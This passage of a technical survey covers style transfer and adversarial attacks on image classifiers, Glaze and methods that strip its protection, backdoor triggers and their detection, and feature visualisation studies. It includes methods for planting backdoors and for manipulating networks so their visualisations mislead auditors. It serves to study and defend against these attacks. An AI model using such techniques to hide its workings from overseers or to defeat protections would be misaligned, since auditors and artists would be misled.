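The experiments with random weights rule out a simple version of Nakano's idea. An untrained ResNet has learned no non-robust features, so they cannot be the reason it fails. A VGG also does not need to learn robust features to succeed. But these results do not refute the claim about layers, because R(f) can be low in an untrained network too. Wang and colleagues took the random VGG's success as a sign that its robustness comes from the architecture rather than the training data.

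The two successful remedies show that neither residual connections nor non-robust features always make style transfer fail. Nakano's robust ResNet-50 still had its residual connections, and a smoothed ResNet-50 keeps its ordinary weights and whatever non-robust features it has learned.

Both explanations could be partly right. Adversarial training might reduce the peaks in a ResNet's activations, and smoothing might make the style loss less sensitive to small perturbations. Researchers could test this by measuring the entropy of a robust ResNet, and R(f) with and without smoothing. The published results are not directly comparable because Ilyas and colleagues measured R(f) in trained networks, while Wang and colleagues plotted entropy for untrained ones.

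### Later comparisons of architectures

*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) tested the entropy explanation on a related task. It used networks' activations to predict which of two distorted image patches people would find more similar to the original. Removing residual connections raised the entropy of the activations, making them nearly uniform in ResNet-50, but did not improve the predictions. High entropy is therefore not a general sign that a network's features match human perception, although it could still help with style transfer.

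The same experiments make it less surprising that a better classifier can be worse at style transfer. Kumar and colleagues found that, beyond a moderate level of accuracy, more accurate networks predicted people's judgements less well. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and people score 73.9, ResNet-18 scored 68.5 with an accuracy of 52.0%, while EfficientNet-B5 scored 67.2 with an accuracy of 66.3%. These scores do not explain VGG's advantage, however, because VGG scored only 67.0 in an earlier study.

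In a larger study of style transfer, *Is Bigger Always Better?* (2023), An, Li and colleagues found that VGG was less exceptional than people had thought. They tested 28 architectures with the original method of Gatys and colleagues, using 1,092 pairs of photographs and paintings. They judged by eye that several VGG networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2 produced finer local textures than the rest, then asked people to rank the pictures made with five of these networks.

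| Network | First places out of 2,072 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 429 | 3.06 |
| VGG-19 | 419 | 2.99 |
| Inception-v3 | 413 | 2.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | 408 | 2.91 |
| GoogLeNet | 403 | 2.88 |

If people had no preference, each network would get about 414 first places and a mean rank of 3. The results were close to these figures, so the five networks were practically equal. ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 both have residual connections, so Wang and colleagues' explanation needs another condition, such as network depth or block design, to account for the poor results with ResNet-50.

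Residual connections cannot explain why others got poor results with GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, because these networks join the outputs of parallel branches instead of adding a block's input to its output. GoogLeNet had needed Fourier variables and random transformations in 2018, yet An and colleagues got results as good as VGG-19's without changing the algorithm. The two experiments may have used different layers, loss weights or trained versions of the network, and some of VGG's reputation may come from settings originally chosen for it.

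## Methods that join style transfer and adversarial attack, from 2017

Style transfer and adversarial attacks already used the same frozen networks and the same kind of gradient. From 2017, researchers also began to borrow losses and training methods from one for use in the other. Some wanted attacks that were faster or harder to notice. Others used small perturbations to protect artists, or used optimisation to find patterns planted in a network.

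### Training a network to make adversarial examples

Fast style transfer had replaced the optimisation of each picture with a single pass through a second network. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, did the same for attacks. They pointed out the parallel themselves and traced the underlying method back to Linden and Kindermann. If g is the second network, θ its weights and f the frozen classifier, training solves

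minimise over θ: the sum over photographs x of [β D(g(x), x) + D(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))]

where D is an L2 loss. The first term keeps the altered image close to the photograph, and a smaller β allows larger changes.

In the second term, r(f(x), t) is the list of probabilities the attacker wants. Baluja and Fischer set the probability of the target class t to 1.5 times the highest probability, then rescaled the list to add up to one. Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 3 probabilities of 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7". If the target is "7", the new probabilities are about 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". The other classes keep their order, so the second network can match the list with less change to the rest of the image.

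The MNIST experiments used a separately trained network for each target digit. With one convolutional design, the classifier gave the target label to 66.6% of the altered digits at β = 0.01, 82.5% at β = 0.005 and 91.4% at β = 0.001. The altered digits looked less like the originals as β fell.

These attacks transferred poorly. In one test, the altered digits fooled the classifier used in training 82.5% of the time, but fooled four other classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time. One of the four differed from the first only in its starting weights, but was still fooled only 15.7% of the time. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rates for the two classifiers still left out from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. A pattern that exploits a quirk of only one classifier is less useful when the loss includes several. Nakkiran's method later penalised perturbations that fooled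 more than one network instead.

On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked the Inception-ResNet-v2 classifier with four target classes. Networks that redrew the whole photograph succeeded 56.6% to 92.1% of the time. Networks that produced only a perturbation succeeded 43.2% to 85.6% of the time for three of the targets. They almost never succeeded for "volcano", even though Baluja and Fischer had used that class to choose their training settings.

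The largest network added nearly the same pattern to every photograph. For the target "soccer ball", this pattern looked like part of a ball. Baluja and Fischer compared it to DeepDream and suggested that the two techniques might be directly related. A pattern that has to work on every photograph cannot depend on the details of any one, which may push it towards something typical of the class. But other designs produced very different perturbations for the same targets, so the attack loss alone does not produce recognisable pictures.

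### Attacking the layers inside the network

Most attacks target only a classifier's output, so they need not change much of what its inner layers encode. In 2019, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu used feature inversion in *FDA* to see how much of the original photograph survived in those layers. They attacked photographs with PGD and inverted the resulting activations. The inverted images looked remarkably like those from the unaltered photographs, even though the classifier's answer had changed. The regulariser probably accounted for some of their natural look, but it did not produce the same resemblance for the attack that Ganeshan and colleagues developed next.

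Their Feature Disruptive Attack aims to change the activations at every layer. At each position in a layer, it calculates the average activation across the channels for the original photograph. It treats channels above this average as support for the current prediction and tries to weaken them while strengthening the rest. For one layer, the quantity to maximise is

log ‖activations of the originally weak channels‖ − log ‖activations of the originally strong channels‖

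Suppose that four channels at one position have activations (6, 4, 1, 1). The average is 3, so the first two channels are strong and the last two are weak. The weak channels have norm √2 and the strong ones √52, and the natural log of the weak norm minus that of the strong norm is about −1.63. If the attack changes the activations to (3, 2, 3, 2), both norms become √13 and the difference rises to 0. The attack sums this difference over many layers and limits how much each pixel may change. DeepDream does the opposite, amplifying the channels that are already strong.

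Ganeshan and colleagues measured each attack's effect by ranking the 1,000 classes before and after it. The table gives their averages for ResNet-152, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 4 brightness steps.

| Attack | Label changed | New label's rank before the attack | Old label's rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the predicted class | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
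| Feature Disruptive Attack | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

PGD away from the predicted class changed the label most often, but usually to a class to which the network had already given a fairly high probability. PGD towards the least likely class led to less related labels but left the old label closer to the top of the ranking. The Feature Disruptive Attack changed the label to one that had been unlikely and also moved the old label far down the ranking.

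The attack was not always better at changing labels. On one adversarially trained network, it changed 80.0% of them, compared with 85.0% for PGD. The extra disruption to the features varied between networks. In the last layer before the logits, the average cosine distance between original and attacked activations was 0.81 for ResNet-152, compared with at most 0.60 for the PGD attacks. For Inception-v3, it was 0.55, compared with at most 0.51.

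The Feature Disruptive Attack did more damage when another program used the classifier's features. Ganeshan and colleagues made adversarial examples against an Inception-v3 classifier and gave them to a captioning system built on a further-trained copy of the same classifier. On a standard scale that compares captions with those written by people, the system scored 103.2 on unaltered photographs, 48.0 after PGD away from the predicted class, 4.9 after the Feature Disruptive Attack, and 2.8 on pure noise. An attack can therefore change the class label without removing the photograph's content from the network's features.

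After a PGD attack, a photograph still worked as the content image in Gatys and colleagues' style transfer method. After the Feature Disruptive Attack, the same photograph produced a badly damaged picture, even though the attack used no information about style transfer.

Ganeshan and colleagues also attacked Johnson and colleagues' transformation networks. The usual PGD loss requires class scores, which these networks don't produce, so the attack targeted inner activations instead. Small perturbations visibly disrupted the stylised output. The evidence on style transfer consists of example pictures, which show that such failures can occur but not how often.

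### A visible style as a disguise

An attacker may not need a perturbation that people cannot see. People are used to dirt, rust and decoration on objects, and may not suspect that a pattern of this kind is there to mislead a classifier. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) describes an attack built on this idea. The attacker chooses an area of the photograph and an example of the style it should have, and then minimises

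style loss + content loss + smoothness loss + λ × adversarial loss

The smoothness loss works like total variation, and λ sets how much weight the wrong label gets relative to a natural appearance. Without the adversarial loss, the method is style transfer confined to one part of a picture.

Adversarial camouflage produced a chosen wrong label in 122 of 150 attempts (81%), compared with 132 (88%) for PGD and 101 (67%) for a method that places a conspicuous patch on the image. The differences depend partly on each method's limits and settings, but the results show that a visible change of style can mislead a classifier about as well as a faint perturbation can. People rated the camouflaged images as much more natural than those with patches. For physical objects, adversarial camouflage averages the loss over simulated viewing conditions, as Athalye and colleagues' attack did.

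Such changes can lie far outside the usual norm balls, even though a person still recognises, for example, a rusty road sign. Suppose a rust pattern covers a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and changes each number there by 0.3. The L2 change is 0.3 × √15,053, or about 37, which is twelve times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used on ImageNet.

A small norm is therefore only one way to ensure that a person would still give an image the same label. An attack can also count as adversarial because the object is still recognisable, or because nothing about it looks suspicious. These conditions fit camouflage better but are harder to check, since they depend on what people see and expect. Defences that protect only a small norm ball are not enough against such attacks, because a network could withstand every perturbation within the ball and still mislabel the rusty sign.

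### Glaze

Artists have used adversarial perturbations to make their style harder to copy. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion can learn to imitate an artist through further training (fine-tuning) on as few as 20 of the artist's works. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presented a free tool that slightly alters an artwork before the artist puts it online. The change is meant to make a generator trained on the altered works learn the wrong style.

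Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a clearly different style, such as a van Gogh oil painting. It then looks for a perturbation δ that moves the features of the original artwork x towards those of the copy:

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(copy)‖² + α × max(0, visible change − p) over δ

Here Φ is a frozen encoder that converts images into the features a generator uses. The first term is the feature inversion loss, with the restyled copy as the target. The second term is zero until the visible change exceeds the limit p. Glaze measures visible change with LPIPS, which compares a frozen network's activations for the two images to estimate how different they look to people.

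Shan and colleagues found that earlier tools, designed to protect photographs from face recognition, worked poorly against image generators. A generator's encoder has to preserve objects, colours and positions as well as style, so a small perturbation cannot move all of these features very far. The restyled copy solves this problem by keeping the same objects in the same places, so its features differ from the original's mostly in style. Because the style transfer isolated style for each artwork, Shan and colleagues did not have to define it mathematically. They made the copies with Stable Diffusion rather than with Gram matrices.

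To test the tool, they trained generators on works by four current artists and 195 historical ones, then asked artists to compare some of the imitations with the originals. The table gives the percentage who rated the protection successful or very successful, with p = 0.05.

| Test | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| Current artists, no protection | 4.6% |
| Current artists, Glaze | 94.3% |
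| Historical artists, Glaze | 93.3% |
| Generator uses a different encoder from Glaze | Over 90% |
| Commercial imitation service | Over 92% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's works protected | 87.2% |
| Attempts to weaken the protection | Over 85% |

More than 92% of the 1,156 artists in the main survey were willing to post works with this amount of change. Nearly a third would accept p = 0.2, at which the change is clearly visible. Some said they would rather lose some image quality than lose control of their style.

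The ratings do not show exactly how the protection worked. Artists also counted it as successful when an imitation was of poor quality, so a high score does not mean that the generator had learned the other style. The difference may not matter to an artist, but it matters when judging attempts to weaken the protection. An attempt that removed most of the perturbation could still count as a failure if it also spoiled the picture.

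Shan and colleagues wrote that Glaze cannot protect works that other people have already downloaded, and that a later method might defeat its perturbations. They saw the tool as a first step that could help artists while legal and regulatory efforts took effect.

### The dispute over whether the protection lasts

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They tried four ways of weakening the protection, mostly with existing standard tools, on works by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each of ten written prompts, five people compared a picture from a generator trained on protected works with one from a generator trained on unprotected works. They judged which picture was closer to the artist's style and, separately, which looked better.

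People should choose the picture based on protected works about half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With the most effective method for undoing the protection, the median rate at which they chose it was above 40% for all three tools. The average rate was similar for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the method's success did not depend on the generator already knowing the artist.

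Glaze also did worse than expected when Hönig and colleagues made no attempt to undo it. With a different standard training program, people preferred the picture based on protected works 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the original Glaze results that it should have been at most 10%. An artist cannot control which training program someone else uses, so this weakness is serious even if nobody attacks the protection.

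Shan and colleagues asked artists whether the protection had succeeded, whereas Hönig and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two imitations. Artists may notice differences that other people miss, although buyers of art may miss them too. Hönig and colleagues wanted artists to take part, but most of those they approached were reluctant. A high rate in their study does not always mean a good imitation, because the generator copied some artists' styles poorly even from unprotected works.

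The protection also varied considerably between artists. For most artists, the pictures matched or beat those made from unprotected works when Hönig and colleagues took the best of the four results for each prompt. This comparison favours the imitator, who gets four attempts against one, but a real imitator could also try several times and keep the best.

Their more general objection is that an artist publishes a protected image first, and an imitator can then choose a method that defeats the protection. Athalye and colleagues could prepare their perturbations for transformations they already knew. An artist can likewise allow for known methods, but not for methods that appear after the image is online.

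Hönig and colleagues shared their results with Glaze's developers before publication. According to the Glaze Project, the developers used these results to make version 2.1 more resistant to the most effective method. The developers had also questioned the methodology of an earlier paper that claimed to remove Glaze's protection. The Glaze Project maintained in a separate note that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the new method's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. The developers had first tested the new method with their own implementation, and they acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better images.

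The replies support the claim that Glaze can improve, but the objection about the order of events still stands, because an update cannot change copies that other people have already saved. Hönig and colleagues also found that version 2.0 did not withstand their methods either. Glaze may still make imitation harder for someone who does not know about the protection or does not try to remove it, but the evidence does not support relying on it as the only reason to put work online.

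In June 2025, the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reported that another international team had found critical weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. People had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio, Glaze makes it harder for a generator to learn a style, while NightShade is designed to make the generator connect the style with unrelated concepts. The researchers hoped to help develop tools that could withstand stronger attacks.

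### Recovering a hidden trigger

Input optimisation can also reveal that someone has tampered with a network. In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters the training so that the network behaves normally unless the image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a small coloured square might make a road sign classifier label any sign bearing it as a speed limit. Ordinary test photographs do not contain the square, so the classifier's accuracy on them does not reveal the backdoor.

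Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, searched for triggers without knowing what they looked like. Some of these researchers later worked on Glaze. They described a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of the pattern shows at each pixel:

new image = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For each class t, they then solved

minimise over m and Δ: the average loss of the new images for class t + λ × the sum of m

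The average is over ordinary photographs, so one pattern has to move all of them into class t. The last term keeps the pattern small. In a network without a backdoor, moving every photograph into one class usually takes a fairly large pattern. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class, so that class should need a much smaller pattern.

Suppose the mask sums for ten classes are 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 9. The median is 69, and the median distance from it is 6.5. The method multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 9.6. The last class is 60 below the median, a ratio of 6.2 to the scaled distance. Wang, Yao and colleagues treated a class as suspicious if its mask was unusually small and this ratio was above 2. In their main tests, the ratio was above 3 for all the networks with backdoors and below 2 for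 the clean ones.

The recovered pattern may not look like the original trigger, because the loss is low for any small pattern that has the same effect. It can still help to repair the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues added the pattern to some training images, kept the correct labels and trained the network briefly on them, which made the original trigger much less effective. The method is weaker against large triggers, because the mask for the attacker's class is then no longer unusually small.

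### Testing whether people can identify the trigger

Detecting a backdoor in a network is easier than working out what triggers it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether optimised images could help people identify the trigger. They planted twelve triggers in an ImageNet classifier: four small patches, four natural features such as a particular object, and four styles applied to whole photographs by style transfer. Because they had chosen the triggers, they could check every answer.

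They compared seven existing methods for making images that reveal what a network responds to. These included feature visualisation with Fourier variables, feature visualisation with a CPPN, adversarial patches, and a method that adds more regularisers to *Neural Cleanse*. They also developed two variants of the most successful method, which uses an image generator to make adversarial patches. People looked at the resulting images and chose the trigger from eight options.

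With the best single method, people identified the trigger 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The optimised images therefore contained useful information, but people still missed about half the triggers, even though these were chosen to be recognisable. The task was also easier than a real investigation because people picked from a multiple-choice list that included the answer.

Casper and colleagues then organised a public competition on the same task. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that the entries set a new record on the twelve triggers, but concludes that helping people diagnose such backdoors reliably is still difficult.

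## Tests of whether optimised images explain a network, from 2020

Casper and colleagues knew which triggers they had planted, but nobody knows in advance what an ordinary unit in a trained network responds to. To score explanations of such units, researchers from 2020 onwards showed people images optimised for a unit and asked them to predict how that unit would respond to photographs.

### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

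In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. They visualised channels of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and measured each channel's response as its average activation over all positions. Each participant saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, would activate it strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

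Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images as references and 92% of the time with real photographs, which served as a simple baseline. With the photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, they were close to chance.

A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap under the same conditions, 72% against 91%. With only one strongly activating reference image, the figures were about 65% and 73%. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who did not. Scores were slightly higher for channels that Olah and colleagues or the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than for random channels, but the difference was not significant. The results therefore do not depend much on which channels are shown.

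Photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage as references, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images. This is reasonable, but the task does not require participants to know exactly what the channel detects. If all the references show dogs and one of the test photographs shows a dog, a participant can answer correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole animal.

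### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Optimised images are supposed to be good at showing whether a channel responds to, for example, a dog's eyes or the rest of the dog. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each with a plain colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

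The experiment involved 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers. Each online participant saw one kind of reference image or none. The kinds were optimised images, photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. The table compares the main results with those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
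|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66% to 67% |

People did better than chance without references, perhaps because covering the main object usually matters more than covering plain background. Optimised images raised their accuracy by seven percentage points, and the other kinds of reference helped about as much, so photographs no longer had an advantage. The two researchers, who knew the task well, got similar results.

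Both studies used one network and one visualisation method, and they tested photographs that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. Borowski and colleagues made these choices to get the best performance, so accuracy could be lower for photographs in between. They also acknowledged that their task does not test other uses of the visualisations, such as comparing networks. Neither study tested whether an optimised image can suggest something nobody had thought to look for, as DeepDream's images of dumbbells with arms attached did.

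Specialists may also disagree about what an optimised image shows. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, asked four pathologists to label real tissue scans and images optimised for a classifier's nine tissue classes. The pathologists' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), fell from 0.75 for the scans to 0.31 for the optimised images. Visually distinctive tissues remained recognisable, but similar cancers were harder to tell apart. The pathologists agreed less about cancer types even on real scans, so some of the confusion comes from the classes themselves.

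### Networks built to give misleading visualisations

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed two ways to change a network's visualisations without changing its behaviour on photographs. Someone could use such changes to try to hide what a network does.

Their first method adds a small circuit to a trained network. Suppose that F is the activation of a unit that detects feathers and D that of a unit that detects doughnuts. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that occur during optimisation. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to

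B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph with F = 6 and D = 0.5 gives B = 0 and C = 6, so the new unit A behaves like the feather detector. During optimisation E is 0, so C is 0 and A behaves like the doughnut detector, and gradient ascent on A produces an image of a doughnut.

The classifier only has to distinguish photographs from noise and from images optimised from noise. It was 99.49% accurate on new images. Geirhos and colleagues gave every output unit of GoogLeNet the visualisation of a different unit, and in another version made the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. Manipulating the visualisations of the whole output layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

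The second method needs no classifier. It uses the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The new output of a unit is

y + max(0, u − m)

where y is the original output, u is the response of an added filter, and m is high enough that the second term is zero for every training photograph. The added filter partly overlaps with the original one, so optimising y also raises u. Once u passes m, the added filter takes over and determines the picture. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy at all.

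Someone who inspects the architecture could notice such additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed only the weights. Their method assumes that the attacker knows roughly where the optimisation will start. Around the likely starting images, around a chosen target image, and in the region between them, further training pushes the unit's activation towards

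−(γ/2) ‖q_t − q‖² + constant

Here q is the set of variables that describe the image, such as Fourier coefficients, q_t is their values in the target image, and γ is a positive number. The gradient, γ(q_t − q), points straight at the target. If the step size times γ is 0.1, each step of gradient ascent covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and 12% of the original distance is left after 20 steps. A second loss keeps the network's activations on real images close to their original values.

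With small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the visualisation became an almost perfect copy of the target. With a ResNet-50 and a target containing a Dalmatian and a tennis ball, it showed the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not their arrangement. The proof that the optimisation reaches the target covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked against visualisations made with random transformations. Bareeva and colleagues proposed a defence that recovers what the unit really responds to.

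The two studies show that an auditor who did not train a network cannot rely on visualisations alone. Adding photographs helps but is not a complete safeguard. Both studies cite earlier work by Nanfack and colleagues, who manipulated which photographs activate a unit most.

### Photographs and optimised images in an ordinary network

Most networks contain no such tricks, so the more important question is whether ordinary training leads to a similar separation. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if an image optimised for the class "cat" explains how GoogLeNet recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, including those in earlier layers. They compared the activations of pairs of images at each layer using a rank correlation, which depends on the order of the activations and not on their exact values. They then rescaled the result:

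(s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_opt is the similarity between optimised images and photographs of the same class, s_same is the similarity between photographs of one class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if an optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For instance, s_opt = 0.32, s_same = 0.50 and s_diff = 0.30 would give a score of 0.1.

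The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, where the activations for an optimised image of a cat resembled those for photographs of cats about as much as the activations for photographs of pizza did. The score rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

This conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. An optimised image may show several cat faces and no sofa, grass or sky, so its activations would probably differ from those of ordinary photographs even if the faces activate the right units. The researchers accepted that the lowest layers might differ, but expected more similarity in the layers that respond to parts of objects. The result is still good evidence that the network reaches a high logit for an optimised image in an unusual way, though it does not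 show which parts of the picture are misleading.

Such a separation is possible because ordinary training hardly constrains how a network responds to anything other than natural images, and optimisation usually starts from noise. Fooling images are possible for the same reason.

The two-pixel network from the beginning shows how this can mislead. Suppose the two pixels are equally bright in all natural images. The first feature, h1 = 2a − b, then equals the brightness a, and its highest value is 1, for an all-white image. Optimising over all images with pixels between 0 and 1 gives (1, 0), where h1 = 2. The formula does respond most to a light pixel beside a dark one, as this picture suggests, but on natural images the unit only measures brightness.

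### What the maximum says about the rest of the function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better optimisation method could solve the problem. They considered whether a person who knows exactly which images give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, can predict the unit's activation for another image.

Suppose the person also knows that the unit is linear, apart from an added constant. The unit h1 = 2a − b has its maximum of 2 at (1, 0) and its minimum of −1 at (0, 1). But so does

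a − 2b + 1

For the all-white image (1, 1), the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. These values lie on opposite sides of 0.5, the midpoint between the maximum and the minimum, so the person cannot tell which extreme the activation is closer to.

Someone who always predicts the midpoint of a unit's range is never wrong by more than half that range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks, including those trained in the usual way, no use of the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. Doing better requires strong assumptions. Knowing a limit on how quickly the function can change helps only if the limit is tight, and even then the person can work out only which extreme is closer. Exact prediction is possible for a linear function of a single input, which is far simpler than an image classifier.

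The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the pictures can still help. The participants who reached 82% saw optimised images from both ends of the range, and they could use their knowledge of what photographs look like. The theorem also covers only two images per unit, while a researcher can add photographs, several different optimised images or tests on altered inputs. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other methods. They also asked developers of new methods to report results from the layer-by-layer similarity test.

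### Images that match a photograph's activations

Maximising an activation usually pushes it far above its natural level, which could explain the strange pictures. Feature inversion rules this out because its target activations come from a real photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used feature inversion to compare networks with people. They generated "model metamers", images that gave nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer, and asked people to say what these images showed.

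Metamers made from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people, although the network treated them as equivalent to the original. This happened whether or not the networks were trained with labels. Some changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the metamers easier to recognise, but a gap between networks and people remained. Other networks also failed to recognise many of the metamers that people could not. Part of the problem therefore seems to lie in how an individual network discards information rather than in what the task requires.

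These results extend Ilyas and colleagues' inversions from noise, where only the robust network produced images that looked like the photographs. They also distinguish two explanations for a low score in the similarity test. An optimised image can look strange because it activates a unit too strongly, but a metamer can look strange even when the activations at the chosen layer are normal.

Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 study of "wormholes" between human categories made limited changes to photographs. Changes computed with ordinary networks hardly affected what people saw. Changes of the same size computed with robust networks often altered people's answers, and could even move them towards a category the researchers had chosen. A robust network can therefore predict some changes in human perception that an ordinary one cannot. This does not contradict the metamer results. The study tested whether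 people notice changes to which a robust network is sensitive, and a network can do well on that test while being insensitive to other changes that people notice, which are the ones metamers reveal.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

Developers of visualisation methods have mostly responded by trying to make their images more like photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier variables of Olah and colleagues did not work well on newer networks. They looked at a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and passes information between all of them. Images optimised for its 1,000 class logits contained much more high-frequency detail than photographs do, which had not been a problem with older networks such as VGG.

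In the Fourier description of an image, each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. If φ stands for the phases and r for the fixed magnitudes, the problem is

maximise the average of S(t(image with magnitudes r and phases φ)) over φ

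where S is the activation and t is a random crop with added noise. Unlike the earlier method, which only slowed the growth of fine patterns, MACO can move the bands of a fine wave but cannot strengthen it. People rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects, so the optimisation still controls most of what they see.

Fel and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 class visualisations for each of three networks. Among other things, they measured how often six other classifiers assigned an image its intended class. The table shows the range across the six classifiers.

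| Network visualised | Earlier Fourier method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 25% to 61% | 64% to 96% |
| ViT | 25% to 62% | 48% to 84% |
| ResNetV2 | 20% to 64% | 82% to 97% |

MACO's images were also closer to ImageNet photographs by two measures based on networks' activations. Those measures somewhat favour MACO, because its magnitudes come from ImageNet. Recognition by other classifiers is more convincing evidence, but it tests whether an image shows the class clearly, not whether it shows how the original network detects that class.

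The researchers therefore repeated the covering task of Zimmermann and colleagues with 174 people, using output units of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT. People who saw MACO images predicted the networks' responses significantly better than those who saw images from the earlier method. The earlier images did not help significantly more than no images. However, no group saw photographs, so the experiment does not show whether MACO images help more than photographs, the baseline that caused the concern.

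Making the images more natural also reduced the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas, FlexiViT's average logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images looked less natural by both measures. They warned that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, because it may leave out unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

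### Visualising the features of a sparse autoencoder

The tests so far mostly concern single channels or classes. With superposition, one channel may respond to several unrelated things, in which case no single picture can describe it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these things by rebuilding a layer's activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Each feature is a function of the activations, so gradient ascent can produce a picture for it, as it can for a channel.

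Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this for a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Starting from noise, the optimisation for one feature first produced round shapes and then objects with the dimpled surface of a golf ball. Flovik did not stop at the picture. To test what a feature does, he multiplied each weight of the network's last layer by

max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the feature's contribution to that weight's input and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the feature associated with churches reduced the network's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. Another feature was active for towers, in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected. An optimised image could suggest the name "tower" for this feature, but only the edit could show which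 class depends on it.

Names can also be wrong when a simple test appears to support them. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect 148 kinds of object from the activations of a ResNet-50, with an average accuracy of 81%. They then trained a second set whose only positive examples were photographs that the first classifiers had mistaken for the object. None of these photographs contained the object, but the new classifiers still detected it with 74% accuracy. Much of the accuracy therefore came from things that tend to appear with the object. The researchers used visualisations, among other methods, to explore what such classifiers had learned, which is the kind of use that Geirhos and colleagues recommended.

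### Sampling from photographs instead of finding a maximum

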